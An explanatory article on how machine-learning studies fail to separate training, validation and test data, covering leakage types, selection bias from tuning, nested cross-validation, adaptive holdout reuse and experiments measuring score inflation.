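# Failures to separate training, validation and test data in machine-learning studies

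## Training, validation and test sets, and how their separation fails

In machine learning, a computer fits a predictive model to past cases. The model takes the known facts about a case and returns a prediction, such as a diagnosis from a scan or the chance of civil war breaking out in a country. Studies that use such models usually report a score for the quality of the predictions, which readers take as an estimate of how well the model will perform on new cases.

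A model's score is a sound forecast of its performance on new cases only if researchers computed it on data that played no part in building or choosing the model. A model fits the chance features of its own data as well as the real patterns, so it tends to score better on those data than on new ones. Researchers therefore divide their data into three sets. The computer learns the model's parameters, the numbers inside the model, from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to choose between models, settings or points at which to stop training. They use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how the chosen model performs on new cases.

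The separation fails when a study has no test set, or when test data influence the model or the choice of model by any route. The usual name for such errors is leakage, a somewhat wider term that covers any information that reaches the model and would be missing when it predicts new cases. The damage is inflation, the amount by which the reported score exceeds the score that the same procedure gets with the sets properly apart. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields that together found leakage in 294 papers, a tally that had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024 according to Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*

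### One small study, from raw data to reported accuracy

Suppose a hospital team wants a model that will recognise a certain disease in future patients. The team has blood measurements from 120 patients, 20 of whom had the disease. Each patient has one row of data and a label that records whether they had the disease. The study is invented, but its size matches a teaching dataset in *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026).

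The team first assigns 84 patients to the training set, 18 to the validation set and 18 to the test set. The assignment is random, except that it keeps the share of sick patients equal, so the sets hold 14, 3 and 3 of them. The team then fills each missing value with the median of that measurement among the 84 training patients, and rescales each measurement using the training patients' mean and spread. It uses the same medians, means and spreads for the other 36 patients, because a future patient would arrive after the team had fixed those numbers. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) tells readers to partition the data before learning any parameter from them, and to "forget the existence of the test set".

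The team next picks a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and tries ten settings for the number and depth of the trees. It fits one forest per setting to the 84 training patients. Each forest then predicts which of the 18 validation patients have the disease, and the team keeps the forest with the best score. The team can repeat these steps as often as it likes, with new settings or another kind of model. At this stage it also fixes the decision threshold, the predicted probability above which it will call a patient sick.

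Once the team has made all its decisions about the model, it may refit the chosen forest on the training and validation patients. It then runs the forest on the 18 test patients. The forest classifies 15 of them correctly, so the reported accuracy is 15/18, or 83.3%. The team must not change the model after this, so it can use the test set only once, as *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* (Isaksen, Nørregaard and colleagues, 2025) points out.

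A team that had fixed every setting in advance would need only a training set and a test set. Once the team compares alternatives on held-out data, the winner's score on those data is no longer a fair estimate, because it won partly by luck. Suppose a team compares ten random forests on 18 held-out patients, and each forest would be right about 85% of future patients. Any one forest has about a 22% chance of getting at least 17 of the 18 right. If the forests' errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the ten did so would be about 92%, and the team would most likely report an accuracy of 94% or more for a model whose true accuracy is 85%. Forests fitted to the same patients share many of their errors, which makes the effect smaller but does not reverse it. The team therefore needs a validation set for choosing the model and a separate test set, which played no part in the choice,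 for estimating its accuracy.

A properly separated test set removes the bias, but results from a small one still vary by chance. In the teaching dataset of Baygin and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 77.8% to 94.4% across 20 random test sets of 18 cases. A test set this small may contain only one sick patient, and a model that misses only that patient still classifies 17 of the 18 cases correctly.

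The sets must stay separate in every step that uses information from the data, including steps that researchers may not think of as part of the model. The table below shortens the rules that Baygin and colleagues give. A feature is one input to the model, here one blood measurement.

| Step | Training set | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps and rescaling | Compute the numbers | Apply them | Apply them |
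| Selecting features by their link to the label | Select | Compare selection rules | Never select |
| Choosing settings or the type of model | Fit the candidates | Choose | Never choose |
| Deciding when to stop training | Fit | Monitor | Never monitor |
| Tuning the decision threshold | Fit the candidates | Choose | Apply only |
| Scoring | Optional check | Guide to selection | Final result |

### Accuracy and AUC

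Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is misleading when one outcome is rare. In the hospital example, a rule that declared every patient healthy would also have been right about 15 of the 18 test patients. Isaksen and colleagues point out that atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, affects about 2% of the population, so a cardiologist who diagnosed it in a random 2% of people, without looking at their heart traces, would be 96.1% accurate.

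The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a classification threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three sick and 15 healthy test patients make 45 such pairs, and a model that orders 36 of them correctly has an AUC of 0.80. The ranking of a single sick patient can move this AUC by as much as 0.33, and Isaksen and colleagues warn that the measure becomes less reliable as the classes grow more unequal. Yet Roth observes that an inflation of 0.04 may be enough to make a medical screening model appear to meet a performance threshold that it does not really meet.

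### Cross-validation and nested cross-validation

Holding back 36 of 120 patients leaves fewer for fitting the model. Cross-validation uses every patient for both fitting and scoring, in different rounds. The team splits the data into, say, five parts of 24 patients, fits the model on four parts, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. In each round, the team redoes the pre-processing from scratch on that round's 96 training patients. The average of the five scores usually varies less than the score from one small test set. In the teaching dataset of Baygin and colleagues, 20 repetitions of five-part cross-validation gave scores ranging only from 85.8% to 90.8%.

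The team can use that average in place of a validation set or a test set, but not both. If the team cross-validates ten settings and reports the highest of the ten averages, it has tuned and scored on the same patients, and the argument about the ten forests applies again.

Nested cross-validation restores the third set. An outer loop holds out 24 patients for testing. On the other 96, an inner loop compares the ten settings by ordinary cross-validation, for instance in four parts, training each candidate on 72 patients and scoring it on 24. The team refits the winning setting on all 96 patients, scores it once on the 24 outer patients, and moves on to the next outer part. With five outer parts, four inner parts and ten settings, the computer fits 5 × (4 × 10 + 1) = 205 models. The five rounds may well choose different settings, so the final figure describes the procedure of choosing and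 fitting a model rather than any single model. Baygin and colleagues caution that nesting does not repair features that the team computed from all 120 patients beforehand, and that it adds little for a model that the team fixed in advance and tested once on a large, untouched test set.

The idea of scoring a prediction rule on data that was not used to build it comes from statistics. Baygin and colleagues trace modern resampling to a principle of predictive data reuse, and the statisticians Mervyn Stone and Seymour Geisser gave cross-validation its general form in the mid-1970s. In 2002, Ambroise and McLachlan used gene-expression data to show that selecting features before cross-validation severely biases the error estimate. Roth credits Varma and Simon in 2006 and Cawley and Talbot in 2010 with identifying the need to keep model selection separate from evaluation.

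### Two meanings of "validation"

Machine-learning researchers use a validation set to tune a model, but in medicine, as in ordinary speech, validating something means confirming that the finished product works. The "validation set" in a medical paper is therefore often what a computer scientist would call the test set. "External validation" follows the medical usage and means testing a finished model on data collected elsewhere or by others.

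Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, examined how the word was used in 201 papers on deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) for diagnosis from medical images. Of these, 118 papers (58.7%) used it to mean tuning alone, 74 (36.8%) testing alone, and 9 (4.5%) both. Of the 74 papers that used it only in the medical sense of testing, 20 had no held-out test data, and in the whole sample 68 of 201 had none. Readers therefore have to find out how the researchers used their data before relying on a "validation accuracy". *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, a systematic review, also describes difficulty in telling whether studies had used an independent external test set.

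Regulators use "validation" in different senses. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks medical-device manufacturers not to use the word for training and tuning. The agency reserves it for confirming, with objective evidence, that a device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The European Union's AI Act uses the machine-learning sense. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, validation data are used to evaluate a trained system and tune its settings, while testing data are used for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market.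 A company that sells the same product in both markets may therefore have to describe the same data in two ways. *CLAIM 2024 Update* (2024), a reporting checklist for medical-imaging AI, avoids the problem by using the phrase "external testing".

### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan group eight types of leakage under three headings: no clean separation between training and test sets, features that the model should not have, and test data from outside the population that the scientific claim is about.

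Four types belong to the first heading. The simplest is to have no test set. The team fits a model to all its patients and reports the accuracy on those same patients. Another type is pre-processing on all data, in which the team prepares the whole table before splitting it. It may fill missing values with medians computed from all 120 patients, or oversample, which means copying or synthesising cases of the rare class to balance the data. If the team copies the 20 sick patients before splitting, copies of one patient can land in both the training and test sets. The harm depends on the step. Across the eight classification tasks in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), rescaling and median-filling on all data had almost no effect on average, while duplicate rows and steps that use the labels consistently raised scores.

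Feature selection on all the data is one of the steps that use the labels. A team with thousands of candidate measurements uses all the patients to find the ones most closely associated with the disease, keeps those, and then cross-validates. Baygin and colleagues give a teaching example with 10,000 features of pure noise and 60 random labels, where accuracy should be near 50%. It is 93.3% when features are selected before cross-validation and 51.7% when they are selected in each round using only that round's training data. Duplicates, the remaining type under this heading, can end up in both the training and test sets when a dataset contains the same record twice or when a team makes altered copies of its images before splitting the data.

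The second heading has a single type, the improper feature. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted hypertension partly from whether the patient was taking drugs to treat it. Such a feature inflates the result even when the split is clean, because the drug record indicates the diagnosis in the test set as well as in the training set. This fault is different from separation failure, and the two need to be distinguished only in studies that have both, where correcting the split alone would leave some of the inflation.

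The types of leakage under the third heading concern the source of the test data. Temporal leakage occurs when a team randomly splits records from several years, so that a model meant to forecast is trained on events later than some of those in its test set.

Samples are dependent when several images or recordings come from one person. If a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set, the model can score well by recognising the person. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study of tissue images that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had the same patients in its training and test data. A group split prevents this by keeping everything from one person in the same set. Protein families also need to be kept together, because related proteins resemble each other much as two scans of one patient do.

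Dependence also makes a dataset look larger than it is. Baygin and colleagues take 600 segments of brain-wave recordings (EEG) from 30 people, 20 segments each, and estimate the effective sample size as

N_eff ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of segments, m the number per person and ρ the correlation between segments from one person. With ρ = 0.6 the 600 segments carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. More rounds of random splitting do not help here. The rounds will agree closely with each other, because each of them has the same people on both sides, and the agreement can pass for reliability.

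Dependence between training and test data is an error for some claims but not others. If a model will be used on people whose earlier recordings it was trained on, researchers can reasonably test it on those people's later recordings. The resulting score is little evidence of how the model would perform on new people. Isaksen and colleagues would interpret it as performance in that cohort only, or as performance in new patients after someone has manually adapted the algorithm to each of them.

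The last type, unrepresentative test data, arises when a team tests on an easier or narrower group than the one it makes claims about. In one autism study that Kapoor and Narayanan discuss, the researchers left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Pneumonia-detection models trained on one hospital's images did not generalize to another's because the hospitals produced images in slightly different ways. This problem can occur without any information passing between the sets, so it is only marginally a failure of separation.

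Real studies can combine several types of failure. Baygin and colleagues describe a team that rescales a whole set of retinal scans together, then assigns each eye separately to the training or test data. The training data would then contain statistical information about the test scans and, for many test eyes, scans of the same patient's other eye.

### Tuning and early stopping on the test set

The eight types do not list tuning on the test set separately, although Kapoor and Narayanan require that the sets stay apart during pre-processing, modelling and evaluation. The error can build up slowly, as when a team sees a disappointing test score, changes a setting and tests again. No test patient ever enters the training set, but after enough rounds the team has chosen its model because it happened to score well on the test patients. Baygin and colleagues call this "test-set erosion", and they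 include changes made in response to a test result, whether to the features, the threshold or even the paper's narrative.

Early stopping is an easily overlooked form of the same thing. A neural network learns in many passes over the training data. At some point, further passes fit chance patterns in those data and make predictions on other data worse, so researchers watch the score on held-out data and stop when it no longer improves. They are therefore using the held-out data to choose a setting, the stopping point. This is ordinary tuning if the held-out data are the validation set, but if they are the test set, the study no longer has data that can serve as a test set, even if the paper still calls them one.

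Roth classified both errors as "selection leakage" and measured their effects on a large collection of tabular datasets. Choosing among model configurations by their test scores raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, and early stopping on test data raised it by 0.008. The smaller effect of early stopping is plausible because the stopping points of one training run resemble each other much more than different configurations do, so picking the one with the best test score gains less from chance.

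Yang and colleagues (2022) called repeated use of the test data "multi-test leakage". Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, object to the name because the training stage receives no knowledge from the test data. They attribute the fault to an evaluation bias that comes from making many comparisons on the same data. They have a point about the mechanism, which differs from that of a duplicated patient and needs a different remedy. But the score is still unreliable, and the separation has still failed, because the test data have influenced the choice of model.

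### Declaring a split and following it

A study declares a split when the paper describes one, and follows a split when the analysis keeps the test data out of every step before testing. A study can do either without the other, because the quality of the description may not match the care taken in the analysis.

A study can also describe its data split in too little detail for readers to judge it. Baygin and colleagues consider it insufficient to state that a study used ten-fold cross-validation, because this doesn't specify which steps came before the folds or whether the folds separated patients or rows. Isaksen and colleagues recommend that authors state explicitly that they split the data by patient. Readers would then know the unit of splitting, and might notice a random split of rows before anybody relied on the result. A random split of rows can fail even when the team follows it exactly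 as declared.

Whether a study kept its sets separate is harder to establish than whether it reported doing so. Researchers may report separate sets in good faith even though their code fills in missing values before the split. Kapoor and Narayanan note that most reviews of leakage examine only the text of papers, and so undercount the errors. They checked twelve papers on civil war prediction, all of which reported a train–test split and shared their code and data, and found leakage in four. They propose that authors fill in a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, which would require much fuller declarations, but they concede that nobody can verify the answers without the code, data and computing environment used to produce the results.

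## Theory: why shared or reused data raise the score

In the hospital example, luck inflated the score of the best of ten random forests. The size of such inflation depends on how many alternatives the team compared, how many cases it used and whether it used the labels to choose.

### Choosing the best of k models

Suppose a team scores k models on the same n test cases, and each model would be right about a share p of future cases. The test accuracy of model i is p + e_i, where the sampling error e_i has mean zero and standard error

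σ = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The team reports the highest score, which is p plus the largest of the k errors. Each error averages zero, but the largest of them does not. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected value of the reported accuracy is

E[best] ≈ p + σ·m_k,

where m_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one model, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

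If 20 models are each truly 70% accurate and are tested on 100 cases, the standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.58 percentage points, and the expected best score is 70 + 1.87 × 4.58, or about 78.6%. With 10,000 test cases, the standard error is one-tenth as large and the expected best score is about 70.9%. Comparing 100 models instead of 20 on the original 100 cases adds only about three points, so the number of models matters less than the number of cases.

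Real candidates rarely have independent errors, because most of them get the same difficult test cases wrong. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error has a part shared by all the models, with variance ρσ², and a separate part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part moves all the scores up or down together, so picking the highest score gains nothing from it, and the inflation shrinks to σ·m_k·√(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the expected best score in the example with 100 cases falls from 78.6% to 73.8%. This fits the observation in *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* that selection bias may be negligible when a study compares only a few stable models.

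The derivation also assumes that all the candidates are equally good. When they are not, the winner's advantage comes partly from luck and partly from being better. Roth splits this advantage into a noise term, which shrinks as 1/√n, and a term for real differences, which does not. Only the noise term is inflation, since the real differences would also appear on a fresh test set.

### Selecting features on all the data

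In feature selection, a team can choose among thousands of features, and it keeps many of the best-scoring ones instead of one. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, the textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), has an example with 50 samples and 5,000 random features, much like the noise data of Baygin and colleagues. True accuracy is again 50% when the two classes are equally common.

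With 50 samples, the correlation between a random feature and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so about 100 of the 5,000 features will have a correlation beyond ±0.33 by chance. Suppose the team keeps those 100, flips the sign of any with a negative correlation, and adds them up. The two classes differ by about 0.8 standard deviations on each feature, so they differ by about 80 on the sum. The standard deviation of the sum within a class is only √100, or 10. The classes therefore lie about eight standard deviations apart, and a cut halfway between them classifies nearly all 50 samples correctly, even though the features are noise.

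Cross-validation does not expose the error if the team used all the samples to select the features beforehand. The held-out samples then show the same chance pattern as the training samples, because both influenced the selection. A new, 51st sample would not show the pattern, and the model would be right about it half the time. If the team instead repeats the selection in each round without the held-out samples, the model should do no better on them than on a new sample.

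Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed the effect on two well-known cancer datasets, one with 62 colon tissue samples and 2,000 genes and the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes. They chose genes using all the samples, then estimated the error of a linear classifier by leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one sample at a time. With only three genes, the estimated error was 6.5% for the colon data and zero for the leukaemia data. When they repeated the gene selection inside each round of ten-fold cross-validation, the errors were about 15% and 5%. The genes carried information about the cancers, so selection bias exaggerated a real result in this case.

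Splitting the data after selecting the genes does not remove the bias. An earlier team had used all the samples to pick three genes, then averaged the test error over 200 random splits, and reported 10.7% for the colon data and zero for leukaemia. To check their correction, Ambroise and McLachlan split the colon samples in half 50 times, selected genes and trained a second type of classifier on one half, and tested it on the other. The corrected cross-validation error was close to the test error, which stayed above 15% however many genes they kept. The bias almost disappeared when they removed the colon samples with doubtful labels, presumably because the remaining samples were easy to classify with almost any genes.

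### Tuning and scoring on the same folds

A team that selects its features properly can still introduce bias when it tunes the model. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* treats this as the milder error and selecting genes on the complete dataset as the severe one. The best-of-k formula may explain the difference, because tuning usually compares tens or hundreds of settings, while gene selection compares thousands of genes.

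The milder error can still be large in small samples. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) simulated datasets of 40 samples, in two equal classes, with 6,000 features. They generated at least 1,000 datasets for each simulation, and in the main simulations the features were pure noise. For each dataset, they computed a classifier's ten-fold cross-validation error at many values of its one tuning parameter and kept the lowest. That lowest error averaged 37.8%, although the tuned classifier misclassified about 50% of 20,000 fresh samples. For a support vector machine with two tuning parameters, the lowest error averaged 41.7%. For both classifiers, the estimate was more than 20 percentage points too low in over a fifth of the datasets.

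Varma and Simon's support vector machine results show the effect of tuning alone, because they repeated the feature selection in every round. They tested each model only on samples that were not used to fit it, so the bias comes from picking the lowest of many error estimates. They put the chance that the lowest of k estimates falls below the true error at 1 − (1/2)^k, which is 97% for five settings. The formula holds only if the estimates are independent, so it overstates the chance for settings that behave alike. According to Roth's summary, Cawley and Talbot's 2010 paper made the general point that searching a grid of configurations overfits the selection criterion.

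*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits Stone as the first to distinguish clearly between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one. Nested cross-validation uses a separate loop for each task. In Varma and Simon's simulations, it estimated the error at 54.2% on pure noise, where the true error was 50%, and at 35.3% on data with some real signal, where the true error was 32.0%.

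Varma and Simon attribute the small excess to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't explain the excess on pure noise, where the amount of training data doesn't affect the true error. A more likely cause is that holding out one sample leaves 19 samples of its class and 20 of the other, which biases the prediction towards the wrong class.

Nesting removes bias only from the choices that the team makes inside the inner loop. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* distinguishes between the bias caused by choosing the best tuning values and the bias caused by choosing the best of ten classification methods. If a team nests the tuning of each method but then reports the lowest of the ten nested error estimates, it removes only the bias from tuning.

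Tuning biases the estimated error downward, but an upward bias can mask this. Holding out more data in each round leaves fewer cases for training, so the models perform worse and the estimated error rises. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* describes a hold-out size at which the two biases cancel. That size depends on the dataset, the modelling method and the number of models compared, so a team cannot count on choosing it.

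### Pre-processing on all the data

Some steps choose nothing and only compute a number from the data, but they can still pass test information to the model. Target encoding, for example, replaces a category such as a patient's postcode with the average label of the cases in that category. Suppose a category has c cases and the team computes the average before splitting. Held-out case i then receives the value

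(y_i + the sum of the other c − 1 labels)/c,

so its own label y_i enters with weight 1/c. In a postcode with five patients, the encoded value of a held-out patient is 0.2 higher if that patient is sick than if the patient is healthy.

This is enough to make a useless category look informative. Suppose postcodes are unrelated to the disease and half of patients are sick. Ranking patients by the encoded value should give an AUC of 0.5, but it gives about 0.75 with five patients per postcode and 0.58 with 50. The inflation is smaller when the model also has informative features. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, adding a useless category to eight datasets inflated the AUC by 0.059 with about two cases per category and by 0.006 with 50.

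Rescaling uses no labels, but if a team computes a feature's mean from all n cases, each held-out case contributes 1/n of that mean and shifts its own rescaled value by an amount of order 1/n. Over p features, these shifts add up to a bias of order p/n, the rate Roth gives. The median dataset in Roth's collection had 18 features and 1,901 cases, so p/n was about 0.009. The rate omits a constant that depends on the model and the data, and it suggests a small bias only when cases far outnumber features, unlike in Ambroise and McLachlan's colon data, where p/n was 32.

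Hastie and colleagues say a team must hold out samples before any selection, with one exception. The team may first pick the features with the highest variance across all the samples, because a filter that ignores the labels "does not give the predictors an unfair advantage". Moscovich and Rosset (2019) tested this advice in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*. They simulated data with 100 or 1,000 features, kept the eight with the highest variance over the training and held-out cases together, and fitted a linear regression.

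The predictors gained no unfair advantage, but the error on the held-out cases was higher than the error on new cases in every setting, so the procedure made the model look worse than it was. A feature can make the top eight because of an extreme value in a held-out case, and the model must then predict that case from the extreme value. In one setting with 100 features and 20 to 25 training cases, the regression had a higher held-out error than a rule that always predicts zero, but a lower error on new cases, so a team relying on the held-out error would have discarded the better model.

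Moscovich and Rosset analyze a simplified version with one selected feature and one held-out case. They prove that the bias vanishes as the sample size n grows with the number of features p fixed. If p grows with n fixed, the ratio of the bias to p/n tends to 1, so the bias grows without limit. But the variance of the outcome in their model also grows in proportion to p, so the bias relative to that variance stays near 1/n.

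Another label-free step can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a team merges all categories with fewer than two cases into a "rare" group. It predicts zero for that group and the category's average outcome for everyone else. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the held-out case counts towards its own category's total, so a single training case is enough to keep the category out of the rare group. A new case needs two. With C equally common categories, n training cases and no noise in the outcomes, the bias in the squared error is

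−(n/C)(1 − 1/C)^n.

With 20 categories and 20 training cases, the cross-validated error is 0.36, but the error on new cases is 0.72. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. When Moscovich and Rosset raised the cut-off to four cases, the bias could be positive or negative, depending on the noise and the number of held-out cases.

Moscovich and Rosset also show that no general guarantee is possible for label-free steps. Their counterexample is a transformation that leaves every case in the study unchanged and turns any other case into one fixed value. A model can then score perfectly in cross-validation but make the same prediction for every new case, however large the study was. Nobody would use such a transformation, and for ordinary steps, whose estimates stabilize as data accumulate, they expect the bias to vanish in large samples. It did so in their three realistic examples when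 the number of features or categories stayed fixed.

### Adaptive reuse of a test set

The best-of-k formula applies to a list of models that the team fixed before seeing any test score. For such a list, standard probability bounds guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − β, all k scores lie within

τ = √(ln(2k/β)/(2n))

of the true accuracies. With 10,000 test cases and β = 0.05, τ is 2.3 percentage points for 1,000 models and only 3.0 points for a million.

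In practice, a team often looks at one score before deciding what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues study this adaptive use of a test set, which they call a holdout set, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The design of the next model then depends partly on the holdout cases, through the earlier scores, so the bound for a fixed list of models no longer applies.

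Their simulation had 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 random features, with labels assigned at random. The analyst kept the features whose correlations with the label had the same sign and passed a small threshold in both sets, then selected the 500 with the largest training correlations. The classifier added these features up, giving each the sign of its correlation. It was over 63% accurate on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. Picking the best of 10,000 independent random classifiers on the same holdout set would have given only about 51.9%.

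Most of the inflation in accuracy comes from combining the features. A feature that passes the threshold typically has a correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels. Over 500 features these correlations add up to about 7.6, compared with a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4, which gives an accuracy of about 63%. The arithmetic is the same as in the textbook example of feature selection, but here the analyst had a separate holdout set and made only the mistake of using it twice.

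Dwork and colleagues derive one bound by counting the histories of scores that the analyst could have seen. If all the scores so far fit into b bits, at most 2^b histories could have led to the next model. A guarantee that fails with probability β for any one history then fails with probability at most 2^b·β for the history that actually occurred. If each score takes a few bits, b grows in proportion to the number of scores k, and so does the number of holdout cases this bound requires. For a list of models fixed in advance, the required number grows only with ln k.

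A holdout set should therefore last longer if each use reveals less information about it. Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst can use the training data freely and submits each model to the algorithm, which compares the model's training and holdout scores. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the training score, and the analyst learns only that the scores are close. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

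The noise gives the procedure differential privacy, which means that changing any one holdout case barely alters the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore learns little about the peculiarities of individual cases. For m submissions, Dwork and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − β every answer is within τ of the truth, as long as fewer than B submissions overfit the training set and n is at least of order

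(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B·ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The bound depends on the number of submissions almost only through its logarithm, as it does for a fixed list. Adaptivity loosens the bound through the factor that grows with B.

The constants in the proof make this guarantee impractical for most studies. With 1,000 submissions, a budget of ten, a tolerance of five points and β = 0.05, the theorem's explicit condition requires about 69 million holdout cases. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's parameters for direct use, and they ran a less cautious version of the method in their simulation. With 10,000 holdout cases, this version prevented overfitting on the random data and still led to a good classifier when 20 of the features carried real signal.

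The same group had laid the groundwork in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which also mentions a related method by Blum and Hardt for machine-learning competition leaderboards. All these bounds cover the worst case, including an analyst who deliberately tries to fit the holdout set, so they do not show whether public test sets become less reliable under ordinary use.

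### Dependence between folds

Separating the data properly removes these biases from a score, but it does not make the usual error bars correct. In ten-fold cross-validation, the ten scores are correlated because any two training sets share eight-ninths of their cases and each test fold is used for training in the other nine rounds.

Suppose that each of K fold scores has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

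σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K.

The usual estimate divides the sample variance of the scores by K, which on average gives σ²(1 − ρ)/K. With ten folds and ρ = 0.1, the true standard error is about 1.45 times the calculated one. A team cannot correct for this by estimating ρ from the same scores, because they provide only two statistics (the mean and sample variance) for three unknowns (the true mean, variance and correlation).

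Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined how often researchers ignore this dependence when they compare models. They reviewed 210 studies that reported their tests clearly enough to judge, published between June 2020 and June 2025 in journals with an impact factor of at least 15. Of these, 204 (97%) used a test that assumes independent folds. Many other studies could not be judged this way, since 1,008 of the 1,875 that compared models did not clearly apply a test or report a confidence interval.

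To measure the consequences, Zeng and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same expected performance, so that every significant difference was a false positive. They made two copies of a dataset, independently shuffled the labels of the same share of cases in each, and trained the same algorithm on both. A valid test at the 5% level should find a difference at most 5% of the time. The two most common tests did so about 19% of the time after one round of ten-fold cross-validation, averaged over 420 scenarios. When they repeated the cross-validation 30 times, the rate rose to 77%, because the tests treat the 300 scores as independent observations. By chance, any finite dataset slightly favours one of two equally good models, and repeated splits of the same data reproduce that advantage instead of averaging it out.

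Roth studied error bars around a single model's score, using three algorithms on about 1,800 datasets. The usual 95% interval from five-fold cross-validation contained the true AUC only about 55% of the time. Replacing the normal distribution with the wider t-distribution, which accounts for there being only five scores, raised that figure to about 70%.

Overlap between folds explains only part of the shortfall from 95%. Roth estimated the "true" AUC on a held-out half of each dataset, so that estimate also had sampling error, probably about as large as the error in the cross-validated score. If so, even a correct 95% interval would contain the estimated AUC only about 83% of the time. An interval calculated in the usual way from five independent scores would contain it about 76% of the time, so dependence between the folds would account for roughly the drop from 76% to 55%.

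## Experiments that introduce one error at a time

Theory predicts how inflation changes with the number of cases, features and alternatives, but researchers have to measure its size in real analyses, usually with a paired experiment. They run the same analysis twice, once correctly (the clean run) and once with a single deliberate error (the leaky run), and subtract the clean score from the leaky one. Both runs use the same data, model and split, so a test set that happens to be easy raises both scores, and the subtraction removes most of that effect.

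Comparing a leaky run with a clean one fails if anything else differs between them. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes a software package that makes this comparison. It omits the significance test if the two runs use different folds, because the folds could then explain part of the difference in scores. In one example, 40 simulated people have three measurements each. The features are random noise, and the AUC is 0.54. Adding each person's average outcome as a feature raises the AUC to 0.92. The folds are unchanged, so the new feature accounts for the increase.

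Three studies planted several errors in the same collection of data. The largest, by Roth, used 2,047 tabular datasets with two outcome classes, mostly from the public repository OpenML. Most experiments used five-fold cross-validation with logistic regression and random forests. As a placebo, Roth also compared clean runs that differed only in random seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices. The AUC of logistic regression was the same every time, while that of random forests had a median standard deviation of 0.0027. Average effects below about 0.003 could therefore be noise.

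*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, by Ankit Sharma, uses only eight datasets, two of them synthetic. Sharma combined them with five errors, three types of model and five random splits, for 600 paired comparisons. Repeated splits of one dataset are not independent evidence, so Sharma averaged the results within each dataset and based the confidence intervals on the eight averages.

The earliest of the three studies, *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024), covers a single field. The researchers used brain scans from four datasets of children and young adults, with between 424 and 7,969 participants. They predicted age, a reasoning score and a score for attention problems from the strengths of the connections between 268 brain regions, which gives nearly 36,000 features per person. They measured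 success mainly by r, the correlation between predicted and actual values, so their effects are not on the same scale as changes in AUC.

### Pre-processing on all the data

In Roth's experiments, rescaling on all the data changed the AUC by an average of 0.000 for both logistic regression and random forests. Removing outliers, grouping values into bins and compressing the features by principal component analysis each changed it by 0.001 or less. When Roth rescaled, encoded and compressed the features in sequence on all the data, the leaky run scored 0.007 lower than the clean one.

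Sharma's results are similar. Rescaling changed the AUC by −0.0001 on average. After Sharma deleted 20% of the values at random, filling the gaps with medians changed it by −0.001. A third of the rescaling comparisons used random forests, which could hardly have shown an effect because they depend only on the order of each feature's values, but the other models showed no effect either. These results fit the p/n rate from the theory, since Roth's median dataset has about 100 cases per feature.

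Brain-imaging studies often need another kind of pre-processing because scanners at different sites give slightly different readings. ComBat, a widely used correction, estimates each site's shift and spread for every feature and removes them. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that running it on all the data changed r by between −0.01 and 0.00. But their datasets came from studies that had already harmonized their scanning, and they expect a large effect if one site scans the patients and another scans the healthy controls. *Impact of leakage on data harmonization in machine learning pipelines* likewise attributes ComBat's improvements to leakage when the classes are unevenly spread across sites, because the correction then makes improper use of the labels.

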